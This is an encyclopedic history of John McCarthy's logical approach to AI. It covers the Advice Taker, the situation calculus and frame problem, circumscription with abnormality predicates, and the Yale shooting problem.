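# John McCarthy's logic-based AI: the situation calculus, the frame problem and circumscription

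## The plan to state common sense in logic, and the frame problem (1958 to 1969)

In logic-based artificial intelligence, a machine stores its knowledge as sentences of a formal logic and decides what to do by deriving further sentences from them. The American computer scientist John McCarthy proposed this approach in 1958 and pursued it for the rest of his career. He wanted above all to capture common sense, the everyday knowledge that a key opens a lock or that a cup moves with the tray it stands on. His situation calculus is a notation for writing facts about actions and their effects. It exposed the frame problem, which is how to state what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Circumscription, which he published in 1980, is a rule for drawing conclusions that hold as long as nothing exceptional is going on.

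McCarthy (1927–2011) trained as a mathematician at Caltech and Princeton. According to Stanford University's obituary (2011), he coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer conference at Dartmouth, invented the programming language Lisp in 1958, and returned to Stanford from MIT in 1962 as a full professor. In 1963 he started what became the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL), which he directed from 1965 to 1980. While he was director, the laboratory occupied the D.C. Power building in the foothills above the campus (Stanford University Archives, *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory records, 1963-2009*). Stanford merged the laboratory's activities into the Computer Science Department in 1980 and reopened it in 2004 under Sebastian Thrun. In 2025 the university announced that Carlos Guestrin would be SAIL's new director and that the laboratory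 would become a center within Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (*Carlos Guestrin to lead Stanford AI Lab*, 2025).

### The Advice Taker

McCarthy presented his plan to state common sense in logic in December 1958 at a conference in Teddington, England, while he was still at MIT. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which would store sentences and deduce conclusions from them. Whenever a conclusion was an imperative sentence, the program would carry it out. An obituary in Communications of the ACM, *John McCarthy, 1927 – 2011*, describes the paper as apparently the first on logical AI.

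McCarthy wanted people to be able to improve the Advice Taker by adding a sentence. His long-range aim was a program that learns from experience as well as people do, and he reasoned that a program must be able to accept a fact from someone before it can learn that fact from experience. In 1958, changing what a program did meant rewriting it, which took someone who understood its internal workings. People improve one another's behaviour far more easily. Anyone can tell a driver that the bridge is closed, knowing nothing about the driver's brain and very little about what the driver already believes. McCarthy counted a program as having common sense if it deduced for itself a wide enough class of the immediate consequences of what it was told and what it already knew.

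McCarthy's example was a trip to the airport. A man sitting at his desk at home wants to be at the airport. The premises are that his desk and car are at home, that his home and the airport are in the same county, that the home is walkable and the county drivable, and that going to a place results in being there. From these premises, the program should derive do(go(desk, car, walking)), an instruction to walk from the desk to the car, as the first step before driving to the airport.

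The language for such sentences is first-order logic. It has names for things (desk, home), predicates for properties and relations (at), and functions that pick out one thing by way of another, as home(q) picks out the home of q. The signs ∧, ¬ and → stand for "and", "not" and "if … then"; ∀x and ∃x stand for "for all x" and "there exists an x". One of the airport axioms, an axiom being a sentence that the system takes as true from the start, is

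∀x ∀y ∀z (at(x, y) ∧ at(y, z) → at(x, z))

or in English: if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. Put "I" for x, "desk" for y and "home" for z, add the facts at(I, desk) and at(desk, home), and the rules of proof deliver at(I, home). The rules operate on the shape of the sentences alone, which is why a machine can apply them.

Logicians can also use models to settle what follows from a set of axioms. A model is any way the world could be that makes all the axioms true, and a sentence follows from the axioms exactly when it is true in every model. So one model in which a sentence is false, however bizarre, is enough to show that the sentence does *not* follow. Adding an axiom can only rule models out, so anything that followed before still follows. Both facts make common sense hard to state in logic.

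The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel heard the talk at Teddington and, according to the transcript in *Discussion of the Paper*, assigned it to a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few that mattered to the problem. He also objected that the conclusion did not soundly follow, since it might be cheaper to take a taxi or better to cancel the flight, and that the premises never mentioned time. McCarthy answered that he had offered the example as a way to think about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical trip. He had deliberately left out premises such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport", because a machine would need one for every pair of places in the county, and nobody carries such a list in their head. A few general axioms should replace the list. He also expected that once the conceptual difficulties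 were solved at this small scale, it would be easy to increase the complexity, but this proved far too hopeful.

Bar-Hillel's remark about time had the longest-lasting consequences. If the man walks from his desk to the car, at(I, desk) has to stop being true. But it was an axiom in the logic of 1958, which had no way to retract axioms.

### What has to be represented

In July 1963, during his first year at the new laboratory, McCarthy wrote a memo, *Situations, actions, and causal laws* (McCarthy 1963), that gave a formal theory of situations and the effects of actions. He still had the Advice Taker in mind. The mature version came six years later in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes 1969), written with Patrick Hayes, at one time his research assistant. The paper was partly a reply to Bar-Hillel's complaint about unstated philosophical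 assumptions, and it drew heavily on the work of philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) counts 35 of the paper's 58 references as philosophical logic and only 17 as computer science.

McCarthy and Hayes split intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solution to a problem follows. The heuristic part is the mechanism that finds the solution and decides what to do. In chess, a page of rules determines which moves win, so the epistemological part is trivial and all the work is in the search. The airport problem is nearly the opposite, because the plan has only two steps and the hard part is writing down what makes it a good plan. Most AI research up to 1969 had been on search, but McCarthy and Hayes devoted their paper entirely to the epistemological part.

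McCarthy and Hayes separated the problem of search from the problem of stating the right axioms by describing two programs. The reasoning program, a successor to the Advice Taker, looks for a strategy that it can prove will reach its goal, and then executes it. The Missouri program, whose motto is "Show me", does not search. An experimenter gives it a proof, and it checks each step. If the proof establishes that the program should do something, the program does it. If even a clever and patient experimenter cannot produce the proof, the fault lies in the axioms, and better search will not help.

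McCarthy claimed more broadly that a logical account of a reasoning problem is worth having even if the finished program never proves a theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many AI researchers dispute this and see no need for such an account in their own work.

What makes a representation good enough? McCarthy and Hayes distinguish three kinds of adequacy:

- A representation is *metaphysically adequate* if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts of interest. Treating the world as particles with forces between them passes.
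- It is *epistemologically adequate* if a person or machine can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. The particle picture fails badly here, since nobody can state "John is at home" or "dogs chase cats" in terms of particle positions.
- It is *heuristically adequate* if the steps of reasoning that go into solving a problem can themselves be expressed in the language. They put this one forward tentatively and did little with it.

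The theory of gases rests on the position and velocity of every molecule, but people know only the pressure and temperature of a particular flask of gas. McCarthy and Hayes found the same gap between what a theory describes and what people know in their own model of the world as a network of interacting automata. They used the model to define words such as "can" and "causes". They said an automaton could do something if some sequence of its outputs would achieve it, regardless of the outputs it would actually produce. This definition gives a deterministic machine alternatives in an exact sense. But the model is useless for recording what we know about a person, because we never know anyone well enough to list their internal states.

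They argued that attaching a numerical probability to every sentence would fail the same test, because people do not ordinarily have the numbers. They thought evolving programs by random mutation was unpromising and possibly dangerous. They also rejected the idea that intelligence is the ability to predict how a sequence continues. Someone who follows a football game well predicts that a tired team will start to fumble, not the exact pattern of light that will reach the retina. A sequence predictor would first have to turn raw experience into useful symbols, which they considered the harder task. This objection has held up poorly, since language models learn largely by predicting the next piece of a text, though it helps them that human writers have already put experience into words.

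### The situation calculus

McCarthy and Hayes based their notation for everyday facts on the *situation*, the complete state of the universe at an instant. No one can describe a situation completely, but it is enough to give it a name, such as s0, and state some facts about it. Situations may also be hypothetical. In one example, a Mr. Smith refuses an offer of $250 for his car. Much about the situation in which he sells is undetermined, such as his state of mind, but enough is determined for him to decide against selling.

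A *fluent* is a property or quantity whose value depends on the situation. The fluent raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s, and the value of time(s) is a number. Time has to be a fluent because two situations that would result from alternative actions may have the same clock time. Adding the argument s resolves Bar-Hillel's worry about time, because at(I, desk, s0) and at(I, car, s1) concern different situations and can both remain true forever.

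Actions connect one situation to the next. McCarthy and Hayes write result(p, a, s) for the situation that results when person p carries out action a in situation s. Where only one person acts, the first argument does no work, and the shorter form is result(a, s). Their axiom for opening a safe with a key then reads:

has(p, k, s) ∧ fits(k, sf) ∧ at(p, sf, s) → open(sf, result(opens(sf, k), s))

If in situation s person p has key k and is at safe sf, and the key fits the safe, then the safe is open in the situation that results from p opening it with that key. Every predicate for something that can change takes a situation as an argument, but *fits* does not, because the axiom treats the fit between a key and a safe as permanent.

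Since result(a, s) is a situation, another action can start from it. The term result(b, result(a, s0)) names the situation after a and then b, and longer plans are written by nesting more such terms. To show that a plan works, one proves that the goal holds in the situation the whole term names. The method extends to plans with loops. In one example, John gets home from his office by walking 17 blocks south, turning right, and continuing until the street sign reads "Chestnut Street". McCarthy and Hayes write this as a small program in the style of the language ALGOL and use a technique of Zohar Manna's to turn it into a single first-order sentence. A proof of that sentence shows both that the walk ends and that it ends at John's home. One premise the proof needs is that Chestnut Street is a finite number of blocks away.

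McCarthy and Hayes acknowledged that the function *result* is an idealisation. Someone asked how they would feel tonight if they issued a challenge to a duel tomorrow may well reply that it depends on what could have driven them to it. In McCarthy and Hayes's view, the function is defined in a representation of the world, not in the world itself.

### The telephone that might vanish

A combination safe raised a further point: to open one, it is not enough that the right combination exists; the person has to know it. McCarthy and Hayes handled this with a function for the person's *idea* of the combination, which may or may not match the real one. To try the device out they took a homelier case, in which p wants to talk to q and does not know the number. The strategy is to look q up in the telephone book and dial. In the starting situation s0 the axioms give p a telephone and a telephone book,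 list q in the book, and place q at home. A further axiom covers the look-up: after it, p's idea of q's number equals q's number. Another covers dialling:

at(q, home(q), s) ∧ has(p, x, s) ∧ telephone(x) → in-conversation(p, q, result(dial(phone-number(q)), s))

The argument looks complete, but the conclusion does not follow. Let s1 be the situation after the look-up, result(lookup(q, Phone-book), s0), when p is about to dial. The dialling axiom applies only if q is at home and p has a telephone in s1. The axioms establish both facts for s0, but all they establish about s1 is that p knows the number. In one model of these axioms, opening a telephone book makes telephones disappear, and in another it drives q out of the house. Both models are absurd but satisfy every axiom, so there can be no proof for an experimenter to show the Missouri program.

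The repair is to write the missing facts in. McCarthy and Hayes replaced the look-up axiom with a longer one, which in the shorter notation, with s′ for result(lookup(q, Phone-book), s), comes to this:

listed(q, Phone-book) ∧ has(p, Phone-book, s) ∧ has(p, x, s) ∧ at(q, y, s) → at(q, y, s′) ∧ has(p, x, s′) ∧ phone-number(q) = idea-of-phone-number(p, q, s′)

Under the added assumptions, looking up a number does not change where q is or what p has, and the proof now works. McCarthy and Hayes called these additions "quite ad hoc", which seems fair, since nobody explaining how to use a telephone book mentions that the caller will still have a telephone after looking up a number.

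Such additions were later called *frame axioms*. Each says that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. The telephone example needed two, but McCarthy and Hayes observed that with n actions and m fluents, one might have to write as many as m times n. Twenty actions and fifty fluents could therefore require up to 1,000. The true figure is slightly lower because each action changes a few fluents. If each of the twenty actions changes two, 40 axioms describe the changes and 960 describe what stays the same. Quantifiers do not reduce this number. One axiom can cover every object that p might own, but looking up a number, dialling it and walking across the room each need one axiom about ownership and another about location.

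Even a computer of 1969 could easily store a thousand sentences, but this scheme undermines the purpose of the Advice Taker, which was to let people improve a program by telling it one thing, without knowing much about what it already contained. Someone who teaches the program a twenty-first action must go through all fifty fluents and declare which ones the action leaves unchanged, and someone who adds a fluent must go through all the actions. McCarthy had told Bar-Hillel that general axioms would make it unnecessary to list every pair of places in the county, but this scheme requires a similar list for every pair of action and fluent.

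Frame axioms can also be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* uses the example of two actions, painting an object and moving it. The obvious frame axiom is that moving an object does not change its colour, but this is false if someone moves the object into a pot of paint.

### The ways out they saw

McCarthy and Hayes discussed all this under the heading "The Frame Problem", and the name comes from their own first remedy. One declares a number of fluents to be attached to a *frame*, and describes an action by naming only the fluents it changes. The rest are presumed to stay as they were. Programming languages already behave in this way. An assignment statement in ALGOL gives one variable a new value, and it follows from the general nature of assignment that the other variables keep theirs. So they proposed to write the action of going from x to y as

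location(p) := tryfor(y, x)

where tryfor(y, x) has the value y if p can get there, and x if something bars the way. Nothing need be written about p's telephone. In spirit this is close to the successor-state axioms of twenty years later, which achieve the same economy inside logic with one axiom per fluent.

They saw the weakness, which is that fluents do not always change separately. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a cup containing a spoon out of a cupboard. The spoon moves too, although nobody assigned it a new location. If the spoon had been in a drawer, it would have stayed where it was. McCarthy and Hayes suggested that ALGOL's block structure might handle components that are independent in some circumstances and dependent in others, but did not pursue the idea.

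McCarthy and Hayes also suggested adding operators for "normally" and "probably" to the logic. Their remaining suggestion came from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been otherwise. After an action, a reasoner would carry over every fluent that held before it and add the action's effects. The result will often contradict itself. Rescher's theory supplies a rational way to restore consistency, and the fluents given up in doing so are the ones the action changed. McCarthy and Hayes admitted that they had not investigated this in detail.

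The cup example shows where this approach would have become difficult. Suppose the robot puts the cup on a tray, and that nothing can be on the tray and in the cupboard at once. The earlier facts that the spoon is in the cup and that the spoon is in the cupboard can no longer both be true. Dropping the second means the spoon moved with the cup, as any child would expect, while dropping the first means it somehow slipped out and stayed behind. Both answers are consistent, so something other than consistency has to favor the sensible one.

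All these proposals are attempts to state a single rule, that an action leaves a property as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the common sense law of inertia. No one can list all its exceptions in advance. First-order logic cannot express such a rule, because a conclusion that follows from the axioms still follows when a new fact, such as the presence of the pot of paint, is added.

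## Circumscription and reasoning with exceptions (1969 to 1986)

The pot of paint is an exception to a rule about what an action leaves unchanged, but rules about what an action achieves have exceptions too. In the telephone example, McCarthy and Hayes assumed that p will know q's number after looking it up and will be talking to q after dialling it. They then listed seven ways this could fail. The page may be torn out, p may be blind, someone may have inked out the number, the telephone company may have printed it wrongly, q may have got the telephone only recently, the system may be out of order, or q may suddenly be incapacitated. An extra condition in the axiom could rule out each of these, but people can always think of more. Nobody can list in advance every condition an action needs to succeed, which McCarthy later called the *qualification problem*.

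In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes sketched a remedy that combined three operators, *normally*, *probably* and *consistent*. An axiom would say that dialling the number of someone who is at home normally leads to a conversation. If a sentence normally holds, and is consistent with everything else in the system, the program may conclude that it probably holds. If someone then adds that the telephone system is broken and that nobody can talk over a broken system, the sentence is no longer consistent with the rest, and the program can no longer draw the conclusion. The difficulty is that no program can decide in every case whether a set of first-order sentences is consistent. McCarthy and Hayes warned that their ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless".

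Meanwhile, programmers built systems that could reason with exceptions before there was a logic for it. Erik Sandewall, a Swedish researcher inspired by the Advice Taker, wrote a system called Lisp A in 1967 with an operator *unless*. As Sandewall recalls in *From Systems to Logic in the Early Development of Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2008), the system accepted unless(t) as long as it had no recorded reason for t, and it kept track of its reasons so that it could withdraw a conclusion later. Planner, a programming language that Carl Hewitt designed at MIT, had a similar operator that succeeded when an attempted proof failed. In the early 1970s Hewitt and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky were arguing against the use of logic in AI, and one of the main complaints against it was that it offered no way to withdraw a conclusion.

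### Why another axiom does not help

The complaint was correct about ordinary logic, where a conclusion survives any new axiom. Logicians call this property *monotonicity*. It holds because every sentence in a proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, and adding axioms does not change that. Adding axioms or ordinary rules therefore cannot make a system drop a conclusion when it learns something new. Reasoning in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion is *non-monotonic*.

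McCarthy argued in *Circumscription* (1980) that people reason this way all the time. His first example was crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Adding more such requirements makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and people will still be able to think of others that are missing.

His longer example was the well-known missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that seats two, and cannibals who outnumber the missionaries on either bank will eat them. Saul Amarel had shown how to represent each state of the puzzle as three digits, which give the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The task is to get from 331 to 000, which can be done in eleven crossings. McCarthy wanted to know what justifies going from the English text to Amarel's digits,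 not how to find the crossings.

McCarthy imagined giving the puzzle to a man who proposes walking half a mile upstream and crossing by the bridge. Asked what bridge, the man replies that the puzzle doesn't rule one out. If bridges are then excluded, he proposes a helicopter, then a winged horse. When he is told the solution, he objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it. By the standards of first-order logic he is right every time, since the sentences of the puzzle have models that contain a bridge and models that contain a sea monster. McCarthy thought it would be cheating to rewrite the puzzle to exclude them, because people solve it as it stands.

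McCarthy proposed that the reasoner should assume that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from the facts. In the river-crossing puzzle, this assumption rules out a bridge, because none is mentioned, but it also rules out oars for the boat. To avoid this, McCarthy expressed common knowledge about boats in the form "a boat can be used to cross a river unless something prevents it", and minimised the things that prevent it. A lack of oars would prevent it, but nothing in the puzzle implies that the oars are missing, so the reasoner can conclude that the boat is usable.

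This makes "something wrong with the boat" a kind of object, which McCarthy expected some philosophers to dislike. He challenged them to express "Besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" in any formalism without such objects. He also distinguished the puzzle from real life, where if six people on a river bank asked for help, the absence of a bridge would only be a hypothesis, and a sensible person might go and look for one.

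### The rule of 1980

To *circumscribe* a predicate P is to assume that it holds only of the things that the axioms force it to hold of. Let A(P) be all the axioms under consideration, joined into one sentence. Let Φ be any condition that the language can express, and let A(Φ) be the same sentence with Φ in place of P. The rule in McCarthy's paper then adds, for every choice of Φ,

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

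According to the formula, if the axioms still hold when Φ replaces P, and everything that satisfies Φ also satisfies P, then everything that satisfies P also satisfies Φ. This means that no narrower condition can replace P without violating the axioms.

In the simplest example the axioms state that a, b and c are blocks:

block(a) ∧ block(b) ∧ block(c)

For Φ(x), choose x = a ∨ x = b ∨ x = c, where ∨ means "or". The first part of the formula, A(Φ), requires that each of a, b and c be identical with one of the three, which is trivially true. The second part requires that anything identical with a, b or c be a block, which the axioms guarantee. The conclusion is therefore available:

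∀x(block(x) → x = a ∨ x = b ∨ x = c)

By circumscription, the only blocks are a, b and c. Adding the axiom block(d) gives A(Φ) a fourth requirement, that d be identical with a, b or c. The axioms don't imply this, so the proof fails and the conclusion no longer follows. The rules of first-order logic are unchanged, but the formula that circumscription adds depends on the whole of A, so a new axiom changes that formula.

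Circumscription also works when the axioms leave a question open. Suppose the only axiom is block(a) ∨ block(b). Substituting x = a for Φ(x) makes the first part of the formula true, because a = a, and reduces the second part to block(a). So if a is a block, it is the only one. Substituting x = b gives the same result for b. Since at least one of them is a block, either a is the only block or b is, but circumscription does not determine which. McCarthy credited Ashok Chandra and Patrick Hayes with suggesting the formula's second part. Without it, the first substitution would prove that every block is a, and the second that every block is b. If a and b are different things, there would then be no blocks, which contradicts the axiom.

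The same idea can be stated in terms of models. If two models have the same objects and differ only in which objects satisfy P, one is smaller when the objects that satisfy P in it are only some of those that satisfy P in the other. A model of the axioms is *minimal* if no other model of them is smaller. In the last example, a model in which both a and b are blocks is not minimal, because the axiom is also satisfied when only a is a block.

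McCarthy proved that whatever circumscription derives is true in every minimal model. If the circumscription formula were false in some minimal model for some Φ, then Φ would satisfy the axioms and hold only of things that satisfy P, but not of all of them. Replacing P with Φ would then give a smaller model, which contradicts the assumption that the first model was minimal.

The converse can fail, since a sentence may be true in every minimal model even though circumscription cannot derive it. Perlis and Minker, in *Completeness Results for Circumscription* (1986), give a counterexample due to the logician Martin Davis, which takes the usual axioms of arithmetic and circumscribes "is a natural number". In the minimal models exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfy the predicate, so every truth about those numbers holds there. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no set of axioms a computer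 could list will prove all those truths. Perlis and Minker also showed that the converse holds when the circumscribed axioms limit how many things can satisfy P, which covers the blocks and probably most everyday cases.

A theory may also have no minimal model. Suppose that some whole number is marked, and that the number after a marked one is always marked too. The marked numbers are then some starting number and every number after it. Removing the mark from the lowest one always leaves a smaller model, so no model is minimal.

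### Whether Tweety can fly

Minsky repeated his case against logic in his 1982 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He said everyone knows that birds can fly, except for ostriches, dead birds and whatever other exceptions people think of, and he asked how a logician could write that down. McCarthy drafted a reply, *A Bird Can Fly* (1982), and found that he had to change circumscription to make the example work.

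The draft used a predicate for being prevented from flying. McCarthy soon generalised it to an *abnormality predicate*, Ab, which marks exceptions of any kind. In its simplest form the bird theory has two axioms:

∀x(bird(x) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → flies(x))

bird(Tweety)

Consider an example with two premises: Tweety is a bird, and any bird flies unless it is abnormal. Ordinary logic does not yield the conclusion that Tweety flies, because the premises do not rule out that Tweety is abnormal. The obvious step is to circumscribe the predicate Ab ("abnormal"), so that as few things as possible are abnormal.

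This fails under the 1980 rule. In one model, Tweety flies and nothing is abnormal, while in another, Tweety is abnormal and stays on the ground. The first has fewer abnormal things, but the rule compares only models that agree about everything except Ab, and these two disagree about flying. The second model is also minimal, because making Tweety normal while keeping it on the ground would break the first axiom. So flies(Tweety) is not true in every minimal model. It follows only that the abnormal things are exactly the birds that do not fly, which doesn't determine whether Tweety flies. The 1982 draft reaches the same result and calls it unusable.

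McCarthy's solution was to let *flies* vary while minimising Ab. This makes the two models comparable, so the one in which Tweety does not fly is no longer minimal, and Tweety flies in all the remaining minimal models. If we add that ostriches are abnormal and that Tweety is an ostrich, Tweety is abnormal in every model and it no longer follows that Tweety flies. Concluding that Tweety *cannot* fly takes a further axiom. Perlis and Minker use a kangaroo to show why a predicate must be allowed to vary. In their example, things are dead exactly when they are not living, and the set of dead things is to be minimised. Fixing the set of living things also fixes the set of dead things, so minimising it achieves nothing. If "living" may vary, it follows that the kangaroo is alive.

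McCarthy published the new version in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1986). For the bird theory, with A(Ab, flies) standing for its axioms, it comes to

A(Ab, flies) ∧ ¬∃Ab′ ∃flies′ [A(Ab′, flies′) ∧ Ab′ < Ab]

where Ab′ < Ab means that everything satisfying Ab′ satisfies Ab, but not the other way round. In words, the axioms hold, and no alternative pair of predicates Ab′ and flies′ would satisfy them with fewer abnormal things. A single sentence replaces the endless supply of instances in the 1980 rule. The price is second-order logic, in which "there exists" and "for all" can range over predicates as well as over things.

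The predicate Ab had to be refined before it could serve a large body of knowledge, because everything is abnormal in some way. A penguin that cannot fly, for example, should still count as normal in having feathers. McCarthy's 1984 draft of *Applications of Circumscription* therefore applies Ab to *aspects* of a thing. Objects in general do not fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 1. Birds are abnormal in aspect 1, and they fly unless they are abnormal in aspect 2. Ostriches and penguins are abnormal in aspect 2. Each further kind of flying object or flightless bird requires two more axioms, and the old axioms stay as they are. The draft treats the frame problem in the same style.

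This goes some way towards the Advice Taker, which people were supposed to improve just by telling it things, but whoever adds the kiwi still has to know that "aspect 2" is the label for the rule about birds flying. Someone also has to decide which predicates may vary, and a poor decision has odd results. McCarthy noted that if *bird* may vary along with *flies*, the theory implies that the only birds are canaries, ostriches and penguins. Every bird is abnormal in aspect 1, so minimising abnormality means having as few birds as possible. If the three species may vary as well, the theory implies that there are no birds. He proposed keeping such decisions in a separate "policy" database but admitted that he was not satisfied with the idea.

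Rules of this kind can also conflict. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans are normally not, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. In some minimal models he is an abnormal Quaker and in others an abnormal Republican, so circumscription leaves open whether he was a pacifist, which seems right on those facts. Where one rule should override another, McCarthy suggested *prioritised circumscription*, which minimises the more important kind of abnormality first, though the draft leaves open how a program would work out the priorities.

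The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published circumscription in 1980, in a special issue that also contained two rival approaches. Raymond Reiter's default logic adds rules of the form "if x is a bird, and nothing shows that x does not fly, conclude that x flies". Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle put an operator for "is consistent" into the language itself. In both approaches, the same axioms can support several incompatible sets of conclusions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the logic provides no way to choose between them.

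### Why not probabilities?

For years McCarthy resisted using probability to handle exceptions, as in saying that a bridge near the missionaries is improbable or that most birds fly. In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes had objected that, besides the lack of numbers, nobody knew how to assign a probability to a sentence containing "for all" or "there exists" so that it matched people's actual degree of conviction. In 1980 McCarthy added that a story about three missionaries and three cannibals has no probability, so it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given the story. He thought it mattered more that people picture the normal case, with no bridge and no sea monster, before these possibilities occur to them. A calculation of probabilities has to begin with a list of the possibilities, which the puzzle-solver has not made.

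Some default assumptions do not depend on how often they are true. In his 1984 draft, McCarthy describes a customer who orders a birdcage and receives one without a top. The builder cannot defend himself in court by saying that nobody told him the bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin and the customer complains about paying for a needless top, the judge will side with the builder, because the customer should have said it was a penguin. This convention would work even if most caged birds were flightless.

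The example is persuasive about conventions, but it does not help with weighing evidence, which McCarthy conceded that circumscription cannot do. In another of Reiter's examples, married men usually live where their wives do, employees usually live where their employer is, and one man has a wife in Vancouver and an employer in Toronto. Circumscription concludes that he lives in one of the two cities. McCarthy remarked that a man who breaks one of these rules is more likely to break the other, but he did not know how to make the system account for this.

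According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many researchers had hoped that non-monotonic logic would provide a general and efficient way to reason under uncertainty, but by the end of the 1980s fully quantitative probabilistic methods were clearly preferable in many kinds of application. In those applications, people evidently found probability estimates that were good enough to use.

### The cost of jumping to conclusions

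Circumscription is usually slower for a computer than careful proof, although McCarthy described it as a way of "jumping to certain conclusions". Eiter and Gottlob (1993), in *Propositional Circumscription and Extended Closed-World Reasoning Are Π^P_2-complete*, determined its computational complexity for propositional logic, the simple case in which the axioms combine a fixed set of true-or-false statements and contain no quantifiers.

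In ordinary propositional logic, a conclusion does not follow if it is false in even one model of the premises. Finding such a model may take a long search, but checking it is quick. Under circumscription the model must also be minimal, and checking that can require a second search through all the smaller candidates. If twenty abnormality statements are true in the model, there are more than a million smaller combinations to rule out. The polynomial hierarchy ranks problems by how many such searches are nested inside one another. Ordinary propositional reasoning is on the first level. Eiter and Gottlob proved that circumscription is on the second, and that it is as hard as any problem in its class there. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) describes how this added difficulty led researchers to study restricted languages in which reasoning takes less computation.

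The difficulty is greater with quantifiers, because the 1986 formula often has no first-order equivalent that an ordinary theorem prover could use. Vladimir Lifschitz identified a class of axioms for which one exists. In 1984, McCarthy reported that no reasoning or problem-solving program yet used circumscription. He worked through the bird example himself with EKL, an interactive theorem prover by Jussi Ketonen, supplying the right choices for Ab′ and flies′ by hand. This exposed several errors in his axioms.

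## The Yale shooting problem and the solutions to the frame problem (1986 to 2001)

McCarthy's 1984 draft contains no EKL proof for its treatment of the frame problem, and that treatment has a more serious mistake than any in the bird axioms. McCarthy treated change as a kind of abnormality. In his example, the only actions are moving and painting blocks. A block's location or colour stays the same through an action unless it is abnormal with respect to that action. Moving a block makes its location abnormal, and painting it makes its colour abnormal. If circumscription minimises abnormality, every other location and colour should stay the same. McCarthy declared the frame problem solved for this small world and included a treatment of it in the version he published in 1986.

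Let T(f, s) mean that fluent f is true in situation s. The general form of the idea is a single axiom:

∀f ∀a ∀s (T(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → T(f, result(a, s)))

A fluent that is true before an action is still true afterwards, unless it is abnormal with respect to that action in that situation. In the earlier example of twenty actions and fifty fluents, this sentence would replace 960 frame axioms. Someone adding a new action to the program would only have to state what the action changes.

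### Load, wait, shoot

In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986), Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale worked out what follows from this axiom. McDermott was also testing his own work, since he and Doyle had devised one of the rival logics of 1980. They complained that logicians studied the technical properties of these logics while people with practical problems used default rules and trusted them to work, and that hardly anyone checked whether the logics gave the intended results.

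Their test case has a victim, a gun and three actions: load, wait and shoot. It needs four axioms:

1. T(alive, s0). The victim is alive at the start.
2. ∀s T(loaded, result(load, s)). Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. ∀s (T(loaded, s) → Ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ T(dead, result(shoot, s))). Shooting with a loaded gun kills the victim, so "alive" is abnormal with respect to that shot.
4. The persistence axiom above.

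Let s1 be the situation after loading, s2 the situation after the wait, and s3 the situation after the shot. The wait represents a period in which nothing of interest happens, and no axiom gives it any effect. Anyone who hears the story concludes that the victim is dead in s3. The axioms have one minimal model in which the victim dies and another in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait.

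| | Intended model | Unloading model |
|---|---|---|
| s0, at the start | victim alive | victim alive |
| s1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| s2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| s3, after shooting | victim dead | victim alive |
| The one abnormality | Ab(alive, shoot, s2) | Ab(loaded, wait, s1) |

Every model of this sequence of actions has at least one abnormality. If the gun is loaded in s2, axiom 3 makes "alive" abnormal with respect to the shot. If it isn't, the gun became unloaded during the wait, which also requires an abnormality under axiom 4. This gives two models with one abnormality each. Circumscription compares the models' sets of abnormalities by inclusion, and neither set contains the other, so both models are minimal. Only what is true in both models follows, namely that the victim is alive in s1 and s2 and that the gun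 is loaded in s1. Circumscription therefore doesn't determine whether the victim survives the shot.

Hanks and McDermott traced the unwanted model to the order in which a reasoner makes assumptions. Someone who works forward from s0, assuming at each step that things are normal, reaches the shot with a loaded gun and has to accept that the victim dies. Someone who works backward from the end, assuming that the victim normally stays alive, has to conclude that the gun became unloaded during the wait and so was not loaded in s2. People reason in the first way, but circumscription allows both. Leaving the question open was reasonable for Nixon's pacifism, but this problem has only one default rule and an obvious answer.

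Hanks and McDermott showed that the problem extended beyond circumscription. They restated the example in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's own logic, and found the same two outcomes. They also found these outcomes when they replaced the situation calculus with a different notation for time.

Two repairs already existed. Yoav Shoham, also at Yale, proposed preferring the models in which abnormality comes as late as possible, which are those in which the victim dies. Lifschitz devised a form of circumscription that minimises a predicate one point at a time and can give priority to earlier situations. Hanks and McDermott objected that circumscription had lost its original attraction, that one simple addition to logic would work for any subject. They argued that if people must first know which conclusions they want and then design a form of minimisation to produce them, the preference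 for late abnormalities is the real theory and the circumscription axioms become "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory". That preference also has limits, because if several years pass before the shot, it is reasonable to assume that the gun is no longer loaded. They concluded that the logics they had considered were "inherently incapable of representing this kind of default reasoning".

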